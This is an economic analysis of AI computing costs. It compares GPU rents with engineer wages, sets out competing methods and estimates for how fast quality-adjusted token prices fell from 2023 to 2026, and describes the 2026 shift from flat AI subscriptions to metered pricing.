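| Engineer's yearly pay | One H100 per engineer | Three H100s | Ten H100s |
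|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $28.54 | $9.51 | $2.85 |
| $100,000 | $11.42 | $3.81 | $1.14 |
| $25,000 | $2.85 | $0.95 | $0.29 |

Patel's figure is in the top left corner. Under several of the other combinations, H100 rents would be near or below their current level, even if AI could fully replace an engineer.

### Who would keep the gain

One of Patel's readers wrote that he "conflates value with price". A GPU that produces work worth $250,000 a year can rent for far less. Suppose three companies could each use one H100, whose output would be worth $250,000 a year to the first, $100,000 to the second and $30,000 to the third. If only one GPU is available, its rent will be above $100,000. If there are three, the rent can't exceed $30,000, because the third GPU would otherwise stand idle, and the first company keeps at least $220,000 of the value. Rent depends on the least valuable use that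 still gets a GPU. It could reach $250,000 only if GPUs were so scarce that no less valuable use could get one.

Customers seem to keep most of the value now. Dylan Patel believes that Meta and the trading firm Jane Street, for example, earn far more from using the models than the laboratories earn from selling them. The laboratories also keep a good deal. He estimates that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt, three to five times what most computing costs. Dwarkesh Patel finds this gap strange because he would expect laboratories to bid up GPU prices until it mostly disappeared. Contracts signed long in advance may partly explain why the gap persists.

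Cheap open-weight models would certainly threaten the laboratories' margins, but they would also bring more bidders for GPUs. If anyone could download a human-level engineer, anyone could profit from renting a GPU to run it. Other readers thought these models would undermine the argument, but they would lower rents only if they did the same work with less computing and demand did not grow enough to offset the savings.

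### How fast supply could respond

Patel breaks the yearly tripling of computing capacity into three parts: better chips (a factor of 1.4), new factories (1.2) and production capacity taken from phones, PCs and other devices (1.8). The third can't last because there will soon be little left to take. He expects AI's share of output on TSMC's N3, a leading chip manufacturing process, to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Taking the rest would then add only another 16% to AI's output. Better chips and new factories alone would increase capacity by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

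New factories depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, with mirrors from Carl Zeiss. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that $6 billion invested in chip factories could eventually support more than $1 trillion of AI revenue, and asked why nobody would pay for more mirrors. Dylan Patel replied that the incentive takes years to reach all the suppliers in a long chain, and that about 100 machines a year was still realistic for 2030.

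So a large rise in rents could last for several years, but it probably would not be permanent. Patel himself expects computing to become cheap again once robots can make chips from raw materials. He also recalls the biologist Paul Ehrlich's bet that a basket of metals would become more expensive over the 1980s. Ehrlich lost, although he would have won in some other decades.

Epoch AI cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Meanwhile, the share of GDP spent on computers rose. People found far more valuable uses for computers, but the price of a computation still fell because supply grew even faster.

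### Wages could fall to meet rents

Restrepo's paper is a theoretical model of an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. In the long run, a worker whose tasks computers also perform earns

$$W = A \times \text{CEU}$$

where *A* is the value of a unit of computing and CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the amount of computing needed to replicate the worker. Nobody would pay a person more than the computing that could replace them. People whose work remains unautomated earn even less than this amount, because a higher wage would make it worthwhile to automate them.

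Patel uses the same equation but holds *W* fixed. If one H100 can replace an engineer, its yearly rent has to equal the engineer's salary. The rent is now about $24,000 and the salary about $250,000. They could meet at $250,000, as Patel suggests, or at $24,000, with no change in rents. If the rent rose and the salary fell by the same factor, they would meet at about $77,000, or $8.84 an hour.

Which of these happens depends partly on what has been holding automation back. If it is a shortage of computing, Restrepo finds that the value of a unit of computing falls steadily throughout the transition, because each additional computer does something less valuable. If the obstacle is that nobody knows how to automate the work, a breakthrough can make the value of computing jump and the pay of the workers it replaces drop. Patel's scenario resembles the second case. Restrepo's model has no dates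 and takes the growth of computing as given, so it can't predict how large either change would be.

### Are today's rents evidence against human-level AI?

An H100 rent of about $3 an hour is evidence against the claim that companies can already use an AI that runs on a single H100 and replaces an engineer paid $250,000 a year. If they could, each would save more than $220,000 a year by renting one, and they would quickly bid up the rent. The current rent is much weaker evidence about human-level AI in a few years, because hourly rents mostly reflect current uses. Falling rents would not rule it out either, because in one of Restrepo's two cases rents keep falling until full automation.

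The purchase price of a GPU is a better guide to expectations, because the buyer gets several years of future rent. CloudZero puts a new system with eight H100s at $250,000 to $320,000, or up to $40,000 per GPU. If buyers saw a one-in-four chance that an H100 would earn $250,000 in just one year of its life, that chance alone would be worth $62,500 before running costs and discounting, well above the price. Buyers therefore seem to consider Patel's scenario unlikely within the life of the chip, or expect the gain to go to someone else. Elon Musk regards electricity as a tighter bottleneck than chips. If he is right, owners of sites with power could collect much of the gain.

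A rise like the 38% of early 2026 would not be evidence for human-level AI, since rents were already around $3 an hour during the 2023 shortage, when models were far weaker. A sustained H100 rent of $9 an hour or more would be stronger evidence. At that price a $40,000 machine would pay for itself in about seven months, assuming running costs of $1 an hour, so owners would be buying as many as they could get. The number of GPUs rented would also have to rise, to rule out a collapse in supply as the cause.

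Even then, the cause might be wide use of AI that helps engineers without replacing them. Comparing rents with pay would help to distinguish this from replacement. An engineer's salary of $250,000 is now about ten times the yearly rent of an H100. If AI that needed one H100 began to replace engineers, that ratio would fall towards one, through higher rents or lower pay. If AI mainly made engineers more productive, their pay could rise along with rents.

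## Token prices at constant quality from 2023 to 2026

GPU rent is one cost of running a model. Sellers charge customers for tokens, with prices quoted in dollars per million. They usually charge less for the text a customer sends than for the text the model writes. Analysts often blend the two rates into one figure.

Estimates of how fast token prices fall at constant quality vary widely. A prominent low estimate is 40% a year, and the highest is a factor of 900 a year. AI work that costs $100 today would cost $60 in a year at the first rate and 11 cents at the second.

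The main difficulty in measuring these prices is holding quality constant. Sellers rarely change the price of a model already on sale. AI gets cheaper mainly because new models do the same work for less, so an estimate depends heavily on the method used to compare new models with old ones.

### The cheapest model above a fixed score

An analyst using the threshold method picks a benchmark score and finds the least that anyone could have paid to reach it at each date. In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) defines this for a single model. Let $s_A(x)$ be the score that model $A$ achieves when it can spend $x$ dollars. The model's "expenditure at fixed score" is the smallest $x$ that reaches the target $\bar{s}$, and it has no finite value if the model can't reach the target at any price. The threshold price at date $t$ is the minimum over all the models then on sale:

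$$P_t(\bar{s}) = \min_{A} \; s_A^{-1}(\bar{s})$$

In March 2025, Epoch AI published a simpler version that used the price of a million tokens instead of total spending. It covered six benchmarks and took its target scores from well-known models. One target was GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science:

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
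|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

A trend line through these prices falls by a factor of 40 a year, while the first and last prices alone give a factor of 27. The fall was uneven, with the price dropping by a factor of 115 in the six months to May 2024 and then hardly changing for the rest of the year. A score of 33% is also low, since guessing would score 25%.

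The estimate that prices fell by a factor of 900 a year comes from the same exam with a higher target, the 53% that GPT-4o scored in May 2024. The lowest price for that score fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, a factor of about 60. The trend is based on only four models, and extending it to a full year gives a factor of about 900. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. Its slowest rate, a factor of 9 a year, applies to older targets such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU, for which the price fell from $2.00 to $0.07 in 19 months.

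Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the 2025 analysis less than ideal evidence because it ignores reasoning models and is probably very vulnerable to contamination, which occurs when a model sees a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, during training. The essay's own rough estimate is a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

That matches the range from Gundlach and colleagues, who priced whole benchmark runs by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used. Their main estimates come from a regression on only those models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is 4.7, but it is based on 13 data points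 and its 90% range runs from 0.7, which would be a price rise, to 32. The rate also depends heavily on the target score within a benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year and that of the lowest band by 1.7.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year. The estimate uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reaches the score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, which cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months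 later.

Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. The cost falls by a factor of 75 a year at that point and by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. A study that follows new achievements for a few months will therefore measure a much faster fall than one that follows old achievements for years.

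### Following each model's own price

The matched-model method compares each product's price with its price a month earlier and averages the changes. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in the consumer price index. A new model enters the calculation only in its second month on sale, because in its first month it has no earlier price for comparison.

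The matched-model method shows that AI model prices fell only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a company changing the token price of a proprietary model after release, which helps to explain the small decline. A matched-model index accurately measures price changes on existing models, but it leaves out the improvement a customer gets by switching to a new one.

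### Regressing price on capability

The hedonic method, which economists have long used for computers, estimates what the market charges for quality and then tracks how that charge changes. For AI models the regression is

$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

where $p_{et}$ is the posted price of listing $e$ in month $t$, $\theta_e$ is the model's capability, and $\beta$ measures how much more expensive a more capable model is. The term $\delta_t$ captures how much prices in month $t$ differ from those in other months for models of the same capability. It is the quality-adjusted price index.

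The three methods can give three different answers for the same market. Suppose that models A and B are on sale in the first year, and that C joins them in the second:

| Model | Capability | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $2 | $2 |
| B | 2 | $8 | $8 |
| C | 3 | – | $4 |

The matched-model index does not fall at all, because A and B cost the same as before.

The threshold price falls by 50% if the target is B's capability, since C is better than B and costs half as much. It doesn't fall if the target is A's capability, because A is still the cheapest model. The change can't be calculated if the target is C's capability, because nobody sold a model that capable in the first year.

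The hedonic index falls by 24%. The calculation is easiest in doublings from $1, so $2 is one doubling, $4 is two and $8 is three. Prices average two doublings in both years, while average capability rises from 1.5 to 2. Fitting the regression to all five prices gives $\beta = 0.8$, so each point of capability adds 0.8 doublings to the price. The second year's models should therefore cost an average of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 doublings more than the first year's. Their average price is the same, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 0.4 doublings, or 24%.

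The right answer depends on the customer. A company that already uses B and can't switch saves nothing, while one that needs B's capability and can switch freely saves half. The hedonic figure covers the whole range of models on sale, so it is the most suitable of the three for adjusting economic statistics, but it may not match any particular customer's savings.

### A hedonic index for 2025 and 2026

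Zhu assembled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived copies of web pages. Each is a list price that blends three parts input text with one part output. Zhu estimated capability from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using a model from educational testing:

$$\text{logit}(s_{mk}) = a_k(\theta_m - d_k) + \varepsilon_{mk}$$

Here $s_{mk}$ is the share of benchmark $k$ that model $m$ gets right, $d_k$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_k$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The logit, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. Ten "anchor" benchmarks, which have results from both older and newer models, put all the models on one scale. Zhu then ran the hedonic regression on 13 months of prices at a time, moving forward one month each time, so that the premium for capability could change.

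From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price fell by 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 0.51 a year in logarithms (0.11 to 0.89). The matched-model price fell by about 7% a year over the same period, or 0.07 in logarithms.

The average price of the models on sale didn't fall. As in the three-model example, the index combines the change in average price with the change in average capability:

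$$\delta_t - \delta_{t-1} = \Delta\,\overline{\log p} - \beta\,\Delta\bar{\theta}$$

Customers were paying slightly more per token for much better models. The average log price rose by 0.07 a year, while the increase in capability, valued at market prices, would alone have raised it by 0.58 a year.

The decline came in steps, with half of the total change in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, two cheap versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, entered in September. Models already on sale hardly affected the index in either month. Because there were so few large steps, the rate depends on the exact start and end dates. Starting one month later, which leaves out the February step, lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

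From January to July 2026 the index rose by an estimated 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. At the average rate for the whole period it would have fallen by 0.30, so the pause was probably more than noise. It coincided with the GPU shortage, when the one-year rental rate for an H100 was rising sharply. More expensive computing may have discouraged laboratories from setting low prices for new models, though Zhu doesn't test this. Record scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index continued to rise during these months, so the pause in the price index did not mean that progress in capability had stopped.

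The index is also unlikely to give early warning of better models. Its largest movements came when new models went on sale, which is also about when their benchmark scores appear.

Large customers often pay less than the list price, so if their discounts grew, actual prices fell faster than the index. The index also weights every listing equally, however few people use it. Zhu could test how much this matters only for 56 models with 2025 usage data from the marketplace OpenRouter. Their quality-adjusted price fell by a factor of 7 a year when every model counted equally and by a factor of 22 when popular models counted for more.

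### Why the estimates remain far apart

The table below gives the main estimates as yearly factors, where a factor of 2 means that the price halves in a year. The third row shows the results of a check in which Zhu applied a threshold method to the same prices, using the median and the 75th percentile of capability in January 2025 as targets.

| Estimate | What is priced | Period | Yearly factor |
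|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Tokens from the same model | 2025–26 | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic | Tokens at equal capability | 2025–26 | 1.7 |
| Zhu, cheapest model | Tokens above a fixed capability | 2025–26 | 1.6–2.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at equal score | 2024–25 | 5–10 |
| Roodman | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 2023–26 | 13 |
| Epoch AI | Tokens above a fixed score | 2021–25 | 9–900 |

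Zhu's threshold results are close to the hedonic estimate and far below the other threshold estimates, so the choice between a threshold and a hedonic index can't explain the whole gap.

Some of the difference between the estimates probably comes from the periods they cover. Epoch AI's data include the price collapse of early 2024, while Zhu's end with seven months of no decline. The targets also matter. In January 2025, 14 models already exceeded Zhu's median target, so any premium for reaching it first may have disappeared. But Roodman and Bye still find a yearly decline by a factor of 4.7 two years after a model first reached a score. The remaining difference may come from the number of tokens that models need, which Zhu's main index leaves out.

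### When the benchmarks are suspect

All of these quality adjustments except the matched-model method use benchmark scores to decide which models are equally good, so prices adjusted this way are not an independent check on benchmarks. If a laboratory trains a cheap model on questions that resemble a popular test, the model's score rises and the price of that score falls, even if the model is no more useful. The benchmark and price trends would then both show progress, but their agreement would not be evidence of it.

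One of Epoch AI's six series is nearly an exception. It uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The price of a model with at least GPT-4's rating fell from $37.50 to $0.07 per million tokens in less than 19 months. The votes don't depend on a fixed set of questions, but they measure which answers people like, and people may not like the answers of the model that does a job best.

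Zhu examined the ten anchor benchmarks for signs of contamination. The most direct test compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but seven of the anchors are older than nearly every model in the data. Zhu also looked for benchmarks on which models of equal overall capability scored differently depending on release year. Of the nine anchors Zhu could check this way, six showed this pattern. Contamination could produce it, but so could other differences between older and newer models.

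Zhu then re-estimated capability without the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of the models hardly changed (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998), but the yearly rate of price decline changed much more. The table shows this rate in logarithms for three ways of handling uncertainty in the capability estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Treatment of uncertainty in capability | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
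|---|---|---|
| Random draws of plausible values (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Shrinking uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Treating estimates as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The drop in the last two rows is large and statistically clear. In the first row, which uses the treatment Zhu chose in advance, the drop is 0.17, with an interval from a drop of 0.67 to a rise of 0.32, so this result does not establish any change. Random draws add noise to the link between price and capability, which makes the estimated decline smaller to begin with.

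A nearly identical ranking can give a different rate because the regression uses the distances between models as well as their order. In the three-model example, suppose suspect tests had overstated B's capability as 2 when it was really 1.5. The order is still A, B, C, but the hedonic fall shrinks from 24% to 16%. The threshold result is unchanged because C is still better than B and costs half as much. But the threshold method is very sensitive to errors that change the order. If the tests had overstated C's capability and it was really worse than B, the 50% fall would disappear.

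Such errors seem most likely with small, cheap models. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that developers often train these models to imitate the output of larger ones, and that models trained this way do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle in other uses. Small, cheap models also set many of the threshold prices. Phi 4, which provides the final price in Epoch AI's series for GPT-4o's score, is a small model of this general kind. Threshold estimates therefore probably overstate how fast the price of useful work has fallen, though nobody has measured by how much.

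### Price per token and price per task

The cost of a job is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the job takes, and the two sometimes move in opposite directions. If C in the three-model example reasons at length and uses three times as many tokens as B, a job that takes B a million tokens costs $8 with B and $12 with C, which is 50% more even though C's token price is half of B's.

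The price per token can also rise while the cost of a task falls. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at about a third of the total cost, according to Epoch AI. Since the number of tokens fell by a factor of almost nine, each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

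Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark, even while the price of achieving a fixed score fell. In one of their examples, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly higher score requires 100 times as much inference, so the best result costs ten times more than before.

Among the models on Gundlach and colleagues' price frontier, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast after they adjusted for the cost of running the test. The best score achieved within a small fixed budget rose much more slowly than the best score overall. Higher spending made much less difference on the mathematics and coding tests.

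Zhu also tried to build a hedonic index of the price per task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The tokens each model used were measured in only one round, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume the same number for every earlier month. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's analysis. The inconclusive result is therefore not evidence against the estimate of 13 a year.

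Even that estimate covers only the cost of answering a benchmark question. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary pointed out that real work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time, each success costs $2 on average, plus the cost of finding out which attempts failed. Checking done by a person won't become ten times cheaper each year. Suppose a job needs $10 of tokens and $10 of checking. A tenfold fall in the cost of tokens would reduce the total from $20 to $11, but a second tenfold fall would save only another 90 cents. Adoption may therefore respond strongly to the first price cuts and barely at all to later ones.

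### Separating progress from competition and hardware

A lower price for the same score can come from better software, cheaper computing or thinner profit margins. Only the first is progress in AI itself. Any company with GPUs can sell access to open-weight models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. To separate the three causes, Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between the price decline for all models and the decline for open-weight models as the effect of competition. They then remove a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs and attribute the rest to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

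Their estimates for frontier models imply the following yearly factors, which multiply to give the total:

| Component | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The factor for algorithms is almost the same on both benchmarks, which gives the estimate some support. It is much smaller than the headline price declines of 13-fold or 40-fold a year, so treating the whole fall in price as technical progress could overstate that progress several times over.

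The factor of about three holds only for the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is less than the hardware improvement alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers design many models for other goals, such as speed. The assumption about margins may also be wrong. Companies that host open-weight models can charge more when GPUs are scarce, as they were in early 2026, when rents for existing chips were rising instead of falling.

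*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), by contrast, attributes essentially none of the fall in token prices to hardware and slightly more than 100% of it to a residual, which Du interprets as innovation in software and model design. But a residual contains everything the analyst has not measured, which can include changes in margins.

Du's own account of the market suggests that profit margins affected token prices. Prices began to fall faster around May 2024, when OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, against $30 for GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered with a model at $0.14. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 for its reasoning model R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du argues that o1's price must have reflected market power, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning for $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek was not selling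 below cost. If Du is right, much of the 96% difference was OpenAI's margin, and when R1 arrived, the price of reasoning suddenly fell by much more than the underlying technology had improved.

### Flagship prices in 2026

Posted prices for the most capable models have shown no steady decline. Du found that prices halved every 1.1 years for models under $0.50 per million input tokens and about every 1.6 years for those from $0.50 to $5. For flagships, which Du defines as models above $5, a steady exponential decline explained only 3% of the variation in price. The most expensive model in Du's data, OpenAI's o1-pro, cost $150 per million input tokens in March 2026.

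Grouping models by price partly guarantees this result. A successor priced below $5 isn't counted as a flagship, so only expensive models remain in that group. GPT-4 cost $30 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 cost $2 two years later, but Du's definitions put GPT-4.1 in the middle group.

Zhu's data avoid that problem because they include models at every price. They also show no decline in posted prices, since the average price of a benchmarked model on sale was about 11% higher in July 2026 than in January 2025. This average covers all kinds of models, so it is only an indirect measure of flagship prices, but it is hard to reconcile with a general fall in token prices. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November at a price that Kan and colleagues considered too high for many tasks.

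How these prices affect adoption depends on what a customer needs. A company whose work an older model could already do can keep switching to cheaper models. A company that needs the latest models has seen posted prices fall little, and may pay more per task because those models use more tokens.

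## Subsidised subscriptions and the move to metered pricing

Until 2026, many of the heaviest users of AI, or their employers, paid a fixed monthly fee instead of paying by the token, often for a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or GitHub Copilot. A flat fee is a weak indicator of both cost and demand, because it stays the same when customers' work takes more computing or when they want to use AI more.

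### How sellers ration at a fixed fee

Once a customer has paid a flat fee, every further token is free, so they have reason to use the AI for anything worth the effort of asking, including work they would never pay for separately. When enough customers do this, the seller runs short of GPUs.

In most markets the price would then rise until some buyers dropped out. According to the consulting firm BCG, AI companies instead capped each customer's usage in a given period, queued requests, or slowed the service down, so customers got a worse service for the same fee.

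Sellers can also change how much reasoning a model does on each request. In early 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, and some users accused it of doing so secretly. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users*, Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, replied that users had complained about how many tokens Claude Code used, and that the company had announced the change. After the change, the same fee bought less reasoning by default, which a chart of subscription prices would not show.

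### One heavy user

Suppose a programmer on a $200-a-month plan uses a billion Claude Opus 4.7 tokens a month. That is heavy use, but Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) report in *AI Value Capture* that their firm, SemiAnalysis, averages nearly five billion per employee.

Anthropic's posted rates for this model are $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output, but input that it has recently processed and stored is only $0.50 per million. Without that discount, a billion tokens would cost more than $5,000. Coding agents benefit from it because they reread the same files. In SemiAnalysis's own coding work, input tokens outnumber output tokens by about 300 to one, and more than 90% of the input is charged at the lower rate. The firm estimates an average price of $0.99 per million tokens, so the programmer's billion tokens would cost $990 at posted rates. The implied subsidy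 is $790 a month.

However, posted rates are not costs. What the seller actually loses depends on its inference margin at those rates:

| Margin at posted rates | Cost of serving the programmer | Gain or loss on the $200 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | $614 | −$414 |
| 70% | $297 | −$97 |
| 80% | $198 | +$2 |

Suppose nine colleagues also subscribe, and each pays $200 and uses a tenth as much. Together the ten use $1,881 of tokens at posted rates and pay $2,000, so the plan as a whole is not subsidised, even though one customer gets an 80% discount.

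That balance fails if light users become heavy users. At a 70% margin, the plan starts losing money once seven of the ten use a billion tokens a month. Coding agents that work for hours without supervision increase customers' usage, so a flat fee can become unprofitable even if the seller never meant to subsidise anyone.

### The 2026 change

Four companies changed their terms within a few months, and they gave different reasons.

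Anthropic's large business customers had paid up to $200 per user per month, which included an allowance of discounted tokens. Under the new terms they pay $20 per seat, and Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* explains that this covers access only. The company bills every token separately at its standard rates. A consultant who negotiates software contracts told The Information that some customers' costs could triple.

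BCG dates this change to April 2026 and reports that Anthropic linked it to a shortage of computing capacity. An Anthropic spokesperson told Gizmodo that it began in November 2025 and gave a different reason, saying that pooling use across an organisation avoids waste by light users and means that "heavy users don't hit walls". Many customers noticed only in April, when their old contracts ran out, so an analyst who dated the change from the news would have been five months late.

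According to BCG, the coding tool Windsurf replaced its flat credits with hard weekly limits in March. The change rationed use more strictly but did not introduce metered pricing. BCG gives no reason for it.

OpenAI presented its change as a way to win customers. From 2 April, businesses could add Codex-only seats with no fixed fee or rate limits and pay for the tokens they used. OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) says this would let small groups start trials easily and see what they were spending. In June the company stopped offering new Codex-only seats on its Business plan, where a standard seat still includes a limited amount of Codex use. BCG's statement that the flat-fee era has ended for enterprise users is therefore too strong for smaller firms.

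GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, was the most direct about costs. Its Copilot plans had measured usage by the number of requests, so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same. GitHub (2026) said it had absorbed much of the rising cost of inference and that this was "no longer sustainable". Neowin's *It's official* reports that GitHub had already paused new sign-ups for several plans. On 1 June it switched to credits that customers spend at published per-token rates.

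Copilot's monthly fees did not change. The basic paid plan still cost $10 but now came with $10 of credits. A price index that tracked the plan's monthly fee would have recorded no change on 1 June, even though heavy users now had to pay much more or use Copilot less.

Under metered pricing, a customer's bill depends on how much they use, but the rate per token still doesn't change with daily demand. BCG expects the next step to be higher rates at busy times. So far, subscription terms have been a late sign of scarcity. H100 rental prices began to rise in January 2026, before all of these changes except Anthropic's, which had drawn little attention.

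### Do the laboratories sell below cost?

A company can make money on every token and still lose billions, because it also pays for research, training and staff. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*), which would bring the loss to $13.5 billion.

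On the adjusted figures, OpenAI spent $20.9 billion. If inference cost $5 billion of that, the company made a 50% margin on inference and spent $15.9 billion on everything else. If inference cost $12 billion, it sold its tokens at a loss and spent $8.9 billion on everything else. The reported loss is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI's prices are below cost.

Anthropic's accounts are more informative because its total costs are close to its revenue. In the second quarter it had revenue of $11.6 billion and operating expenses of $10.6 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Those expenses include training and salaries, so inference alone must have cost less than customers paid for it.

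The Sacra figures for that quarter imply that Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure, including research. Even if all of that had gone to inference, the inference margin would have been about 52%. If inference took 40% to 50% of it, the range Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel suggest for AI laboratories, the margin was roughly 76% to 81%. This fits the estimate by Nishball and colleagues that the margin rose from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026.

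These margins are averages. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from metered tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions, so profits on metered tokens could easily cover losses on the heaviest subscribers.

In the third quarter Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which is weak evidence of a return to subsidies. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing, but it also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and pay in shares, Anthropic made an operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%, down from 19%. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that came from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

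### Are subsidies unwinding?

Tunguz (May 2026) used posted token prices to argue in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* that cheap AI was ending. Google's prices were tripling each year, and OpenAI's flagship price had fallen and then risen. In his view, AI companies cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and raise them when cash is tight. He thought all three leading companies had reached the second stage.

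Anthropic does not fit this pattern well. In Tunguz's own data, its prices held steady or fell, and according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), only two companies outside banking had more cash at the end of June. A low price also doesn't have to mean a subsidy. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025, but Nishball and colleagues think its margin on them rose because better software and newer chips had made each token much cheaper to produce. In their tests on an open-weight model, Nvidia's GB300 produced about 17 times as many tokens per second as an H100 and cost only 70% more to own and run, which would reduce the cost per token by about 90%.

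Prices have also fallen since Tunguz wrote. On OpenAI's rate card for business customers, a GPT-6.2 Sol token costs half as much as a GPT-5.6 Sol token. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes part of the company's recovery to "aggressive price cuts". Despite the cuts, OpenAI's adjusted loss per dollar of revenue shrank from $1.50 to $1.09. That could mean tokens became cheaper to produce, or just that fixed costs such as research were spread over more sales.

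Tunguz's claim is better supported if it is about flat-rate plans, which he does not discuss. GitHub admitted that it had been absorbing costs, and it stopped doing so. A company can sell metered tokens at a large profit and still have undercharged heavy subscribers, and the evidence for both is fairly good. The case that high margins will last is weaker. Nishball and colleagues argued in May that competition would not erode them, because no laboratory had enough computing capacity to serve the whole market. But between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue.

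### Measuring adoption when prices are subsidised

Subsidies undermine counts of users and tokens more than other indicators. Under a flat fee, these counts measure how much AI people use when another token costs them nothing. They record present use accurately but are a poor guide to how much people would use at a price that covers the cost, and sellers with generous investors can delay charging that price.

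Revenue is misleading in a different way while customers are moving from subscriptions to metered pricing. Suppose the programmer with the $200 plan moves to a $20 seat plus metered tokens, and responds by cutting use from a billion tokens a month to 300 million. The new bill is $317, so revenue from this customer rises by nearly 60% even though use falls by 70%.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first two quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion according to Williams, while old contracts were expiring and customers were moving to metered terms. Some of that increase may have come from higher bills for the same work, so it probably overstates the growth in use. The 47% rise in the third quarter is somewhat better evidence of growing use. Nolan reports that Anthropic attributed it to higher usage, and that price cuts reduced it by about five percentage points.

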